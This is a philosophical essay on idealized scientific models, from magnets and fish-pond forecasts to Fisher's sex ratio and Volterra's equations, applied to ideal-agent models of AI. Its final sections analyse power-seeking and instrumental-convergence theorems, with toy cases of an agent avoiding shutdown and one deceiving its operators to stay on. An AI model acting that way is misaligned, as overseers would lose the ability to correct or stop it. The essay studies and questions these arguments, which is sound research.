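Earman's worry was about spontaneous symmetry breaking. An iron magnet, for example, points in one direction although the laws that govern its atoms are the same in all directions. In its strict mathematical form, this effect occurs only in infinitely large systems. Real magnets are finite, so the rule seems to imply that the effect isn't genuine. Earman considers two replies. One is that a large finite system may come close enough to the strict effect to explain what we observe. The other is that, if quantum field theory is true, every physical system really is infinitely extended, so there is no idealization to remove. He prefers the second but grants that there is room for dispute.

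The first reply raises the question of what exactly has to survive. Boiling is a similar case, since the usual theory describes it as a jump in some property and only an infinite system can have a true jump. Norton uses a simpler function, (x/L)²ⁿ, where L marks a wall and n is a whole number, to show why this need not trouble us. The function is smooth for every finite n, but when n is 1,000 its value is about two billionths 1% inside the wall and more than 400 million 1% outside it. The effect therefore vanishes for every finite n if it is defined as a strict jump, but survives at large n if it is defined as a very steep rise. Norton concludes that real boiling consists of changes so rapid that no observation could tell them from jumps.

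Philosophers still disagree about whether explanations of boiling need the infinite system. *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, places Norton and Earman among those who play down the role of infinite systems, and Robert Batterman among those who think they are indispensable. The practical lesson for Earman's rule is to state the effect before testing it, since the wording can change the result. "A perfect reasoner never holds inconsistent beliefs" fails for every real reasoner, while "a better reasoner holds fewer inconsistent beliefs" might be true of many.

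The rule guards against effects that the idealization creates, but not against effects that it hides, such as the cooperation between players who cannot count to 100.

### Slightly wrong equations

In all these examples, someone makes a false assumption more accurate and watches one quantity. But scientists often use a model to predict step by step, feeding each result back in. Their predictions can then go wrong because either the starting values or the equations are slightly wrong.

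A system shows the butterfly effect, or sensitivity to starting values, if, however small a distance we choose, there are two starting points within that distance whose paths later separate widely. Structural stability concerns changes to the equations instead. A system is structurally stable if, after any small enough change to its equations, we can match the new paths one to one with the old ones by shifting every point only slightly. Otherwise it is structurally unstable.

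*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) shows how a small error in the equations can ruin a prediction. In its example, r is the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. One student thinks next week's value will be 4r(1 − r), but the true law is nine-tenths of this plus 0.32r(1 − 2r² + r³). The two laws never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. A second student knows the true law. Neither student knows the starting value exactly, so each applies their own law to the same 1,024 possible starting values to get a probability forecast.

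The forecasts overlap fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The second student's forecast remains as good as her information allows, because a spread of starting values accounts for the uncertainty about where the system began. The first student's forecast gives high probability to things that don't happen. When the researchers repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting clouds, his eight-week forecast agreed with hers only about a quarter of the time. Knowing the exact starting value would not have helped him, since his law soon takes that value to the wrong place.

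Even his four-week forecasts are worse than they look. In the same thought experiment, the student opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, at odds based on his probabilities. The gamblers know no more than he does and bet a tenth of their money each round on outcomes whose probability falls in a given range. Seven of the nine gamblers multiplied their money at least tenfold over 2,500 rounds. In repeated trials, most casinos that started with £1,000,000 went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none survived past about 40.

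Some of his conclusions hold up. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two forecasts look alike again, because by then both describe how often each population size occurs in the long run. The small error in the law ruins the medium-term forecast but barely changes the long-run pattern, though Frigg and colleagues caution that this may not be true of other systems.

Frigg and colleagues argued that even the slightest error in the equations of a nonlinear model compromises its value for decisions, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who uses such a model to forecast. They supported this with theorems suggesting that many systems are structurally unstable. They acknowledged, however, that the step from instability to badly wrong probabilities was plausible but unproven.

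In reply, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, argue that structural instability is much weaker than chaos. (The "hawkmoth effect" is a supposed counterpart of the butterfly effect.) In a chaotic system, as usually understood, almost every nearby starting point quickly leads to a different future. Structural instability requires only that some tiny change in the equations would disrupt the pattern of paths, however unlikely that change is and however long it takes to matter. "Almost all" also has a standard meaning for nearby starting points but not for nearby equations.

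Nabergall and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from practice is mixed. Climate scientists find that most small changes to their models make little difference. But a week or more before Hurricane Sandy, one weather model predicted the storm's landfall in New York very accurately, while another, only slightly different, predicted that it would head out to sea. Adding viscosity to the equations for an ideal fluid also matters enormously. Viscosity plays no role in most of the flow, but without it aeroplanes could not fly. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that we have to look at the evidence for each model separately.

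Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, an error in the model's structure limits the probability forecasts it can give. This is narrower than the 2014 claim about nonlinear models in general, and easier to defend. The fish pond example shows that a nearly correct law can give bad forecasts, but one example can't show how often that happens.

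Anyone who predicts an AI agent by repeatedly applying a model of its decisions may be in the first student's position, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Even if the model is almost correct about one decision, its prediction of the hundredth may be far off.

### Close in score, far apart in behaviour

For an agent, a natural choice of e is the fraction by which its expected score falls short of the best possible score. The bounded agent that Richens and colleagues defined is close to the ideal in this sense. By definition, a small e lowers the score only slightly, so an agent with e = 0.01 gets at least 99% of the best score. But this does not guarantee that the agent behaves much like the ideal one.

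Suppose an AI system buys supplies for a company from one of two sellers, and an order from the first is worth 1.00 to the company and an order from the second 0.99. An ideal maximizer always buys from the first, but an agent whose average order is within 1% of optimal may always buy from the second. If the agent is within a smaller fraction e of optimal, it can still send the second seller up to a share 100e of its orders, which is 10% when e is 0.001. The 100 is one divided by the gap between the two values. If the gap were 0.0001, the agent would need to be within 0.001% of optimal to guarantee that at most 10% of its orders go to the second seller.

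This is the same problem as with drag. For any given gap between the two sellers, an agent close enough to ideal behaves almost like the ideal one, but no degree of closeness is enough for every gap. If the sellers are exactly equal, we cannot predict even the ideal agent's choice.

Near-optimal agents can differ in more important ways than their choice of seller. In the slot-machine problem with three plays, always taking the safe gamble scores only 4% less than the best policy. So an agent within 5% of optimal may never try the machine and never learn anything about it, while the ideal agent always tries it first. With very many plays, never trying the machine scores nearly 18% less than the best policy, so an agent within 5% of optimal can't do this. A longer task therefore makes a good score more informative about behaviour here, whereas a longer fall made the vacuum formula less accurate.

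How the agent falls short also matters, as it did for the capsule and the ellipsoid. One agent might try to choose the best option but slip at random once in a hundred orders, while another might accept any option worth at least 99% of the best. Both get at least 99% of the ideal score, but the first buys from the better seller 99% of the time and the second may never do so. Both approach the same ideal maximizer as the slips become rarer and the threshold rises toward 100%, so we could not tell from the ideal which of the two we had.

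Arguments about AI often conclude that an agent will take a certain action because that action scores best. To apply this conclusion to a nearly ideal agent, we also need to know how much the agent would lose by doing something else. The prediction is fairly safe if that loss is large compared with the agent's usual shortfall, but if the loss is small, the prediction may fail even for a very capable agent. It may then fail for an ideal agent too if we have slightly misjudged the values, since an error of 0.02 in the value of either seller could reverse their order.

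An agent can behave almost like the ideal agent and still score much lower. Suppose a task requires every step to go right, and at each step an agent does what the ideal agent would do 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it cannot correct them, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Its success rate depends roughly on the error rate times the number of steps, much as kt mattered for the falling body. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% a step, and it completes the thousand-step task about 37% of the time.

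## Minimal models and what they would have to show about agents

Some successful models barely resemble any real system, and their makers do not intend to make them more realistic. These minimal models include only the factors that make a difference to the pattern someone wants to explain. If the perfect maximizer is a minimal model, it might not matter that no AI system resembles it.

Philosophers give two accounts of why a minimal model can explain a phenomenon. Michael Strevens thinks it explains by keeping the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. To find them, we start from a correct causal model and remove a cause. If the model no longer implies the phenomenon, that cause makes a difference and has to stay. The false parts of the finished model indicate which causes do not matter. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* illustrates this with Boyle's law.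 Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Theorists often explain the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but a thin gas behaves as if they did not, so the assumption indicates that collisions are irrelevant.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models explain for reasons other than their accuracy. Their main example is the lattice gas, a model of flowing liquid in which particles move on a hexagonal grid, one step at a time, in one of six directions. When some of them meet and their momenta add up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real liquid works like this. But with thousands of particles, thousands of steps and some averaging, the flow closely resembles that of a real liquid, including the parabola that describes how the flow varies across a pipe. The lattice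 gas shares three features with water: particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. Batterman and Rice say that the model explains the flow because we can show why the flow doesn't depend on the other details, which differ between the model and water and from one liquid to another.

### Universality classes

Physicists have a precise version of this argument for fluids and magnets. Liquid water and its vapour can coexist only up to 647 kelvin, the critical temperature, and for carbon dioxide the limit is 304 kelvin. As a fluid warms towards this limit, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to ε^β, where ε is the remaining distance to the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature. Batterman's *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) reproduces 1971 figures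 in which β is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. If the temperature gets ten times closer to critical, the density difference falls by a factor of about 2.2 in either fluid.

Magnets lose their magnetism in the same way when they warm. The standard simple model of a three-dimensional magnet has a β of 0.315, which matches the fluids within experimental error. For a two-dimensional magnet, such as a thin film, β is 1/8, and the factor is only about 1.3. So in this respect a three-dimensional magnet behaves more like a fluid than like a two-dimensional magnet.

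Physicists explain this with a procedure called renormalization. A simple model treats a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows, each pointing up or down. The procedure divides the grid into blocks of nine arrows, replaces each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine did, shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, and repeats. Each round discards detail, but near the critical temperature the large-scale pattern survives because clusters of aligned arrows occur at every size. Very different systems arrive at the same fixed point, a description that further rounds leave unchanged, and the systems that share a fixed point form a universality class. A system's class depends only on its number of dimensions and its symmetry. If a theorist gradually changes the forces between the atoms in a model of nickel until it becomes a model of iron, β stays the same. Strictly, only an infinite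 system reaches the fixed point, so the dispute over infinite limits that Norton takes part in arises here too.

### Why there are as many sons as daughters

The biological case needs only arithmetic. Many species produce about as many males as females, and in 1930 the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher explained why. Suppose a generation of 20 males and 80 females has 200 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average 10 children each and the females 2.5. A parent with four sons can expect 40 grandchildren, and a parent with four daughters can expect 10. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, that tendency will spread. Once there are 40 males to 60 females, the averages are 5 and 3.3, so the advantage of having sons is smaller. It disappears at 50 of each, and if males become the majority, parents of daughters do better. The population therefore returns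 to equal numbers whichever sex is in the majority.

This assumes that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. More generally, suppose M males and F females will have N children in total, and a son takes a units of resources to raise and a daughter b. A parent who puts one unit into sons gets 1/a sons and so N/(aM) grandchildren. The same unit put into daughters yields N/(bF). Neither choice is better when aM = bF, which means that parents as a whole put equal resources into the two sexes. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, there will be one male for every two females.

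The derivation holds whether the animals pair for life or one male fathers most of the young, because it uses only averages, and the average son has N/M children in either case.

Other details do matter. Fisher's assumptions include random mating and parents who differ in their mix of sons and daughters, according to *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2018) mentions bees as a case where the two sexes do not take the same resources to produce. According to *Discover* magazine, the biologist W. D. Hamilton found that the argument fails for some genes on the sex chromosomes. In humans, for example, a gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so extra sons help it spread however many males there already are.

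### Does an explanation need to show why the details are irrelevant?

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, doubts that Batterman and Rice have found a distinct kind of explanation. He argues that if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one universality class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, yet scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. Membership in the same class is also a feature the model and the liquid share, so the account may turn out to be another explanation by common features, the kind it was supposed to replace. Batterman and Rice also want an explanation to include why such different fluids share the features that matter. Lange thinks this is unnecessary, since symmetry can help explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the fluid is symmetrical.

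Povich agrees on the last point, since few explanations would be acceptable if we also had to explain everything they cite. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a ramp because they are round. We can accept this without knowing why colour has no effect on rolling, or why these particular things are all round. He also thinks renormalization shows that details are irrelevant but not why. In his view, a minimal model explains by correctly representing whatever the phenomenon depends on, causally or not, which lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Fisher's model fits this description well, because we can change the parental investment a son requires and calculate the new sex ratio.

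*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice on the ground that they are explaining why many different systems flow alike rather than the behavior of any one liquid. The lattice gas is one of those systems, so it makes no sense to ask why it explains water and not the reverse. Without a demonstration that the details are irrelevant, the resemblance between the lattice gas and water could be a coincidence, and an engineer would not know how far to rely on it.

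This last point seems right about prediction, whatever we think about explanation. Povich can do without the demonstration because people have watched many round things roll. It is much harder to do without one for systems that do not exist yet, such as highly capable AI.

Observation can partly replace a derivation. In 1945, well before renormalization, E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids near their critical points and found that, suitably scaled, they all fell on one curve. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, argues that scientists may rely on a universality class even if nobody can explain it. One of his examples is the Eden model, which starts with one filled site on a grid and repeatedly fills a random empty site next to a filled one. Murray Eden designed it to model growing cells, and others have since used it for epidemics, forest fires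 and city growth. Rice adds that sharing a class with a real system is one way to justify inferences from the model to the system, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to explain the system.

### Is the perfect maximizer a minimal model?

Anyone who wants to use the expected-utility maximizer as a minimal model of capable AI has to say which pattern it explains, such as capable systems making consistent choices or trying to avoid being switched off. They must then show that the pattern does not depend on a system's network design, training, or limits on computation and memory. If one of these does matter, we need to know which systems it excludes, just as Fisher's equal sex ratio excludes bees because their male and female offspring take unequal resources to produce.

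The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem resembles Fisher's argument. It concerns only an agent's choices, so it applies to any architecture, provided the agent's preferences meet its four conditions. But whether they do may depend on architecture, training and resources, and the theorem doesn't establish that they do. Fisher's argument has conditions too, but biologists can check them by counting offspring and estimating the resources parents use to raise them. It is more doubtful whether AI systems meet the theorem's conditions.

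Resource limits matter to some patterns. Neyman's players could cooperate throughout the repeated prisoner's dilemma only because their memory was limited, so a model without memory limits leaves out a factor that affects cooperation. Memory limits may still be irrelevant to other patterns, but someone would have to show this for each one.

Nobody seems to have shown, by derivation or measurement, that architecture, training and resources are all irrelevant to any of the patterns that worry people about advanced AI. A derivation could start from the bounded agent that Richens and colleagues define, since a result proved for it covers every system that performs well enough, however it works inside. Researchers could also follow Guggenheim and measure one behaviour across systems that differ as much as possible. They would need to vary the training as well as the network, because systems with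 the same ingredients can belong to different classes, as in the case of the thin magnet.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Even a proof that these details are irrelevant would be worth little if the model fitted every possible behaviour. Fisher's model excludes a lot. If his assumptions hold and sons and daughters require equal parental investment, a population cannot stay at one male to four females. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, among others, objects in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that expected-utility maximization on its own excludes no behaviour. He is criticizing the argument that a capable AI will be coherent, that a coherent agent maximizes expected utility, and that the AI will therefore pursue goals in the way people fear.

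*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, restates the objection with a creature that only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, the creature is a perfect maximizer, though it has no goal in any ordinary sense. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also from AI Impacts, points out that we can do the same for any agent by choosing a utility function that ranks what the agent actually did above every alternative.

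This works because nothing limits what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices. But if we treat "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was a cherry" as different outcomes, we can assign a utility of 1 to every outcome the agent picked and 0 to every outcome it turned down. The agent then has a utility function and breaks no rule.

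The usual reply is to let the utility function depend only on which fruit the agent ends up with. The three choices can go eight ways, and rankings fit six of them. The restriction gets much tighter with more options. Ten items make 45 pairs, and the choices can go in about 35 trillion ways, of which only 3.6 million, or about one in ten million, fit a ranking. A ranking also yields predictions. If nine of the choices form a chain in which each item beats the next, the other 36 follow. The unrestricted function predicts none of them, because we can only write it down after seeing what the agent does.

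Simple goals exclude even more patterns. If the ten items have different prices, "take the cheaper one" fits exactly one of the 35 trillion. Some people also use simplicity to decide which systems have goals, and say that a system pursues a goal if the shortest way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as a maximizer. A good chess program's moves are easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code. For the twitching creature, "it will twitch again" is shorter than any description of a goal and predicts just as well.

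People who know little about computers may predict a laptop best by supposing that it wants something, so the test may partly measure their ignorance. We could instead compare the lengths of computer programs that predict the behaviour. The result would depend on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount.

No coherence theorem implies that an AI system's goals will be simple or will concern outcomes. People who expect them to be need other evidence, for instance that developers reward systems for results or, as AI Impacts argues, that coherence still creates some pressure toward such goals.

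The restriction can also be too tight. Suppose an AI agent could finish a task faster by using a password it isn't authorized to use, but takes the slower route. Both routes lead to the same final result, so a utility function over final results alone assigns them the same value and cannot explain why the agent avoids the password. Utility functions over whole histories can fit this behaviour, but they can fit any other behaviour too. To use the maximizer as a minimal model of this agent, a researcher would have to say in advance which parts of the history count.

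## Robustness across several models, tested on the claim that agents seek power

Scientists can test whether a false assumption matters by replacing it with a different false assumption and checking whether the result stays the same. This is one reason to use multiple-models idealization, in which scientists build several models that are each wrong in a different way and put the most trust in the results they share. The approach looks promising for ideal-agent models of advanced AI because it needs only several unrealistic models, which are easy to write down, and nobody can write down a realistic one.

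The ecologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for robustness in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He first imagined a complete model of an ecosystem, which might need 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters. Some of the parameters would take a lifetime to measure, the computers of the day could not solve the equations, and a solution would mean nothing to us. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality to make exact predictions about particular cases. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism, hoping that their equations were like frictionless planes and that small departures from reality would cause only small errors. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision and predicted only that one quantity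 would be larger than another.

Even a flexible model makes artificial assumptions, so Levins treated the same problem with several models. If they all led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. One of his models has two kinds of environment. Another has a continuous range of environments and gives each species a fixed total of fitness to spread across that range. Both ignore genetics, so he added a third model with one gene that has two variants. In all three, species evolve broad niches if the variation in the environment is large enough and unpredictable.

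Levins contrasted this with a fragile result. He said the standard equation for growth in a limited habitat implies that species that breed faster have smaller average populations. But if predators from outside the model also eat a fixed fraction p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the most the habitat can hold and r is the breeding rate. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 0.5 settles at 800, so the faster breeder has the larger population.

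Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, disputed the trade-off, arguing that some changes improve a model in all three respects. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that only a poor model can be improved in every respect. If adding terms to an equation always helped, he argued, no one would have a reason to stop. He also thought that extra detail can make a model less realistic. For example, a model that says plants need nutrients is accurate, but one that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a model of an agent that specifies only a memory limit implies that other limits don't matter.

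Weisberg, in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), reads Levins as mainly justifying the use of several idealized models. Veit (2019), in *Model Pluralism*, goes further and claims that scientists need more than one model for almost any aspect of any phenomenon. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, doubts that using several models is a kind of idealization, and thinks Weisberg misdescribes how climate scientists use groups of models.

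### Poisoning predators and prey

Weisberg divides robustness analysis into four steps.

1. Collect several models of the same phenomenon and see whether they share a result.
2. Look for the structure that the models have in common and that produces the result.
3. Translate both into claims about the world, which gives a statement of the form "other things being equal, a real system with this structure will show this result".
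4. Vary the models further to find out when the link breaks.

His main example comes from the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra, who wanted to explain why the share of predatory fish in Adriatic catches rose when the First World War reduced fishing. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Volterra's equations are

dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so their growth rate, r − aP, averages zero, and the average number of predators is r/a. By the same reasoning, the average number of prey is m/(ab). The ratio of prey to predators is therefore m/(br).

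A poison that kills both species at an extra rate d raises m to m + d and lowers r to r − d, so the ratio of prey to predators goes up. This result is called the Volterra principle. If r is 0.5 a month, a is 0.01, b is 0.1 and m is 0.2, there are on average 200 prey and 50 predators. A poison with d = 0.1 changes this to 300 prey and 40 predators. A farmer who sprays to get rid of the prey ends up with more of them, because each predator now dies sooner and needs denser prey to replace itself before it dies. Fishing has the same effect as a poison, so less fishing means relatively more predators.

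Levins noted that Volterra's equations leave out time lags, the animals' physical condition, and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. We can add crowding by assuming that the habitat holds at most 1,000 prey. The two populations then settle at 200 prey and 40 predators without the poison, and at 300 and 25 with it. The ratio of prey to predators rises from 5 to 12, compared with 4 to 7.5 without crowding, so the principle still holds.

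The models have a common structure. When the populations are steady, the predators eat exactly the gV prey that would otherwise be added, where g is the prey's growth rate without predation. The predators turn this into bgV new predators, which must replace the mP that die. So V/P = m/(bg), however the predators hunt. The poison raises m, so the principle holds unless g rises enough to make up for it.

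The link no longer holds if the predators live mainly on other food. Suppose this food supports up to 100 predators, which multiply at a rate of 2 a month when scarce. Each predator adds 0.002 a month to the prey's death rate, and the prey's own growth is as before. The poison then cuts the prey from 600 to 420 but the predators only from 100 to 95, so the ratio of prey to predators falls from 6 to 4.4.

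### When false models agree

Orzack and Sober also doubted that agreement between models is evidence. If we knew that one of the models was true, any result they all shared would be true as well. But scientists use robustness analysis when they know every model is false, and then the agreement may reflect only something the models have in common.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that models that differ in some of their false assumptions usually share others, so a result that holds in all of them may still depend on the shared falsehoods. They concluded that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. Suppose, for example, that three models each have an independent 30% chance of giving the wrong answer. The chance that all three are wrong is 2.7%. If they also share an assumption that has a 20% chance of making them all wrong, that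 chance rises to about 22%, and adding more models with the same assumption cannot bring it below 20%.

Levins maintained that an inference is more reliable when several models support it. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends his view for evolutionary genetics, with the modest claim that robustness analysis is a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

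The formula behind the Volterra principle, V/P = m/(bg), follows by arithmetic, so evidence is needed only to show whether a particular predator depends on a particular prey, which field biologists can check.

### One way to be off and three ways to be on

The same method applies to one of the main arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue them. This claim is called instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares it to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel sometimes.

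Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and stay there. In one state it is shut down, and in the other three it stays on. It first chooses whether to accept shutdown, and if it declines, it chooses among the other three states. Suppose also that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent stays on with probability 3/4.

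An agent that picks its first action at random stays on with probability 1/2, so the tendency to stay on disappears if we replace the ideal agent with this very crude one. An agent that picks one of the four final states at random and then steers towards it stays on with probability 3/4, the same as the ideal agent. An agent whose goals rank shutdown first always accepts shutdown.

### What the theorems prove

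Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general versions of the first result. They model an agent that sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent can get from there onwards, averaged over a range of reward functions. If each reward in the four-state case is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being on with three states to choose from has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

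The word "most" needs a definition, because there are infinitely many reward functions. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. If the four rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 assignments. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove inequalities that hold for the full set of reassignments, whatever the starting rewards.

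Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. For any state in which the agent can stay forever, at least as many reassignments of rewards make it better to end up elsewhere as make it better to end up there. With three or more such states, the inequality is strict for some starting rewards. Shutdown is such a state because an agent cannot leave it, so these agents tend to avoid it. Another result also covers agents that discount the future at any rate, but it requires the futures open after one action to include a copy of those open after the other, a condition they concede is hard to satisfy.

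The shutdown result concerns where an agent ends up, not the route it takes, so a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still pause there. Turner and colleagues also construct a small example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the extra power helps a few goals a lot but is a detour for most. They had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it from others.

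*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It treats a decision procedure as a function from a parameter, such as a utility function, to the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some reshuffling of the parameter turns every case in which it favours the first set into one in which it favours the second. If there are n such reshufflings, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then among all the reshuffled versions of any parameter, at least n times as many lead the procedure to favour the second set as the first.

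Turner and Tadepalli use the example of the video game Pac-Man, with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A utility maximizer survives in four of the six, and a utility minimizer also survives in four. An agent that favours better outcomes without always choosing the best is very likely to survive in the same four as the maximizer. They describe a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, as fitting the same pattern, but it does so more weakly by their own numbers. It survives for certain in two cases and has an even chance in the other four, though its average chance of survival is still two thirds.

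These models agree because they all give the agent two ways to survive and one way to die, and they count every assignment of utilities equally. In Weisberg's terms, these features are the models' common structure. The tendency to survive does not depend on the agent being good at getting what it wants, since an agent that minimizes its utility survives as often as one that maximizes it.

The theorem does not cover an agent that always does the same thing, or one too weak to reach other outcomes, because neither is retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the 2015 learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its reward cannot send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing its reward can send it to a different room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable,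 and that sufficiently capable agents will therefore tend to seek power. If they are right, this tendency gets stronger as real agents approach the ideal.

But the same theorem can also imply that most reward assignments lead an agent to its death. Suppose an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* dies unless it first goes down the ladder, and its rewards attach to its five possible moves instead of to where it ends up. For four fifths of the reassignments of those rewards, the agent prefers one of the other four moves and dies. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this kind of case, though they think such agents would be less useful. So what the theorem implies about an AI system depends on whether the system's goals concern the results of its actions or the actions themselves.

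### Useful for a goal, and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asked what follows if a perfectly rational agent has random desires. He found that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and keeping more choices open. He did not find all the tendencies that Bostrom listed, and concluded that the ones he found give at most weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

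A simple example reproduces the bias against chance. Suppose an agent can choose a certain outcome, X or Y, or an even gamble between Z and W, and the four utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The gamble is best only 29% of the time, because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is rarely very high. With ten certain outcomes and one gamble, the gamble is best about 3% of the time, and each certain outcome is best nearly 10% of the time.

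Gallow also proves that if an agent with random desires chooses a complete plan in advance and sticks to it, then for any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This is compatible with the 3/4 in the four-state case, because shutdown beats any particular one of the other three states half the time but beats all three only a quarter of the time.

David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes instrumental convergence as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful and hence will pursue it. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), questions the inference from usefulness to pursuit. Even if power would help an agent achieve most of its goals, the agent may have other goals that it is unwilling to sacrifice for power. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk*, Gallow also separates the claim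 that agents will find power useful from the claim that they will pursue it. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that AI agents will care so little about the consequences of pursuing power that they accept the disempowerment of humanity.

We can add such a penalty to the four-state case. Suppose the agent can stay on only by doing something it dislikes, such as deceiving its operators, and this lowers the reward of each state in which it stays on by c. With rewards between 0 and 1, it prefers to stay on with probability 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This falls to about 1/2 when c is 0.25, so a dislike worth a quarter of the range of rewards is enough to cancel the tendency to stay on. When c is 0.5, the probability is about 0.27. Thorstad's objection does not refute the theorems, which leave out such penalties, but it does block the inference from them to a forecast.

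*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the claim. Tarsney concludes that it contains at least an element of truth but may not help much with prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, if one action leads to a choice between states 1 and 2 and another to a choice between states 3 and 4, which action gives more power depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that puts every state within reach serves every goal at least as well as the alternatives, leaving aside what the agent gives up to take it.

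### The assumption all the models share

Turner and Tadepalli vary how the agent decides, from maximizing to satisficing to choosing at random. But all of these models assume the same distribution of goals, in which every way of assigning rewards to outcomes counts equally. For the four-state case, the table gives the probability that the agent stays on when this distribution changes too.

| How the agent chooses | Random, independent goals | Shutdown always ranks first | Shutdown always ranks last |
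|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best final state | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the worst final state | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks a final state at random | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Picks its first action at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three very different agents agree in the column for random goals, but a comparison with the other columns shows that this agreement is not strong evidence. The models are not independent in Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's sense. Adding more ways of choosing to the table would not help us determine which column real AI systems belong in.

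Even when goals are drawn at random, the probability of staying on depends on how we list the outcomes. With three ways to stay on and one shutdown state, it is 3/4. If shutdown in the morning, at noon and at night are separate states with their own rewards, it falls to 1/2. Turner and colleagues avoid this by treating shutdown as a single state. That is reasonable if nothing after shutdown matters to the agent, but an agent may well care about when it shuts down or what it has finished by then.

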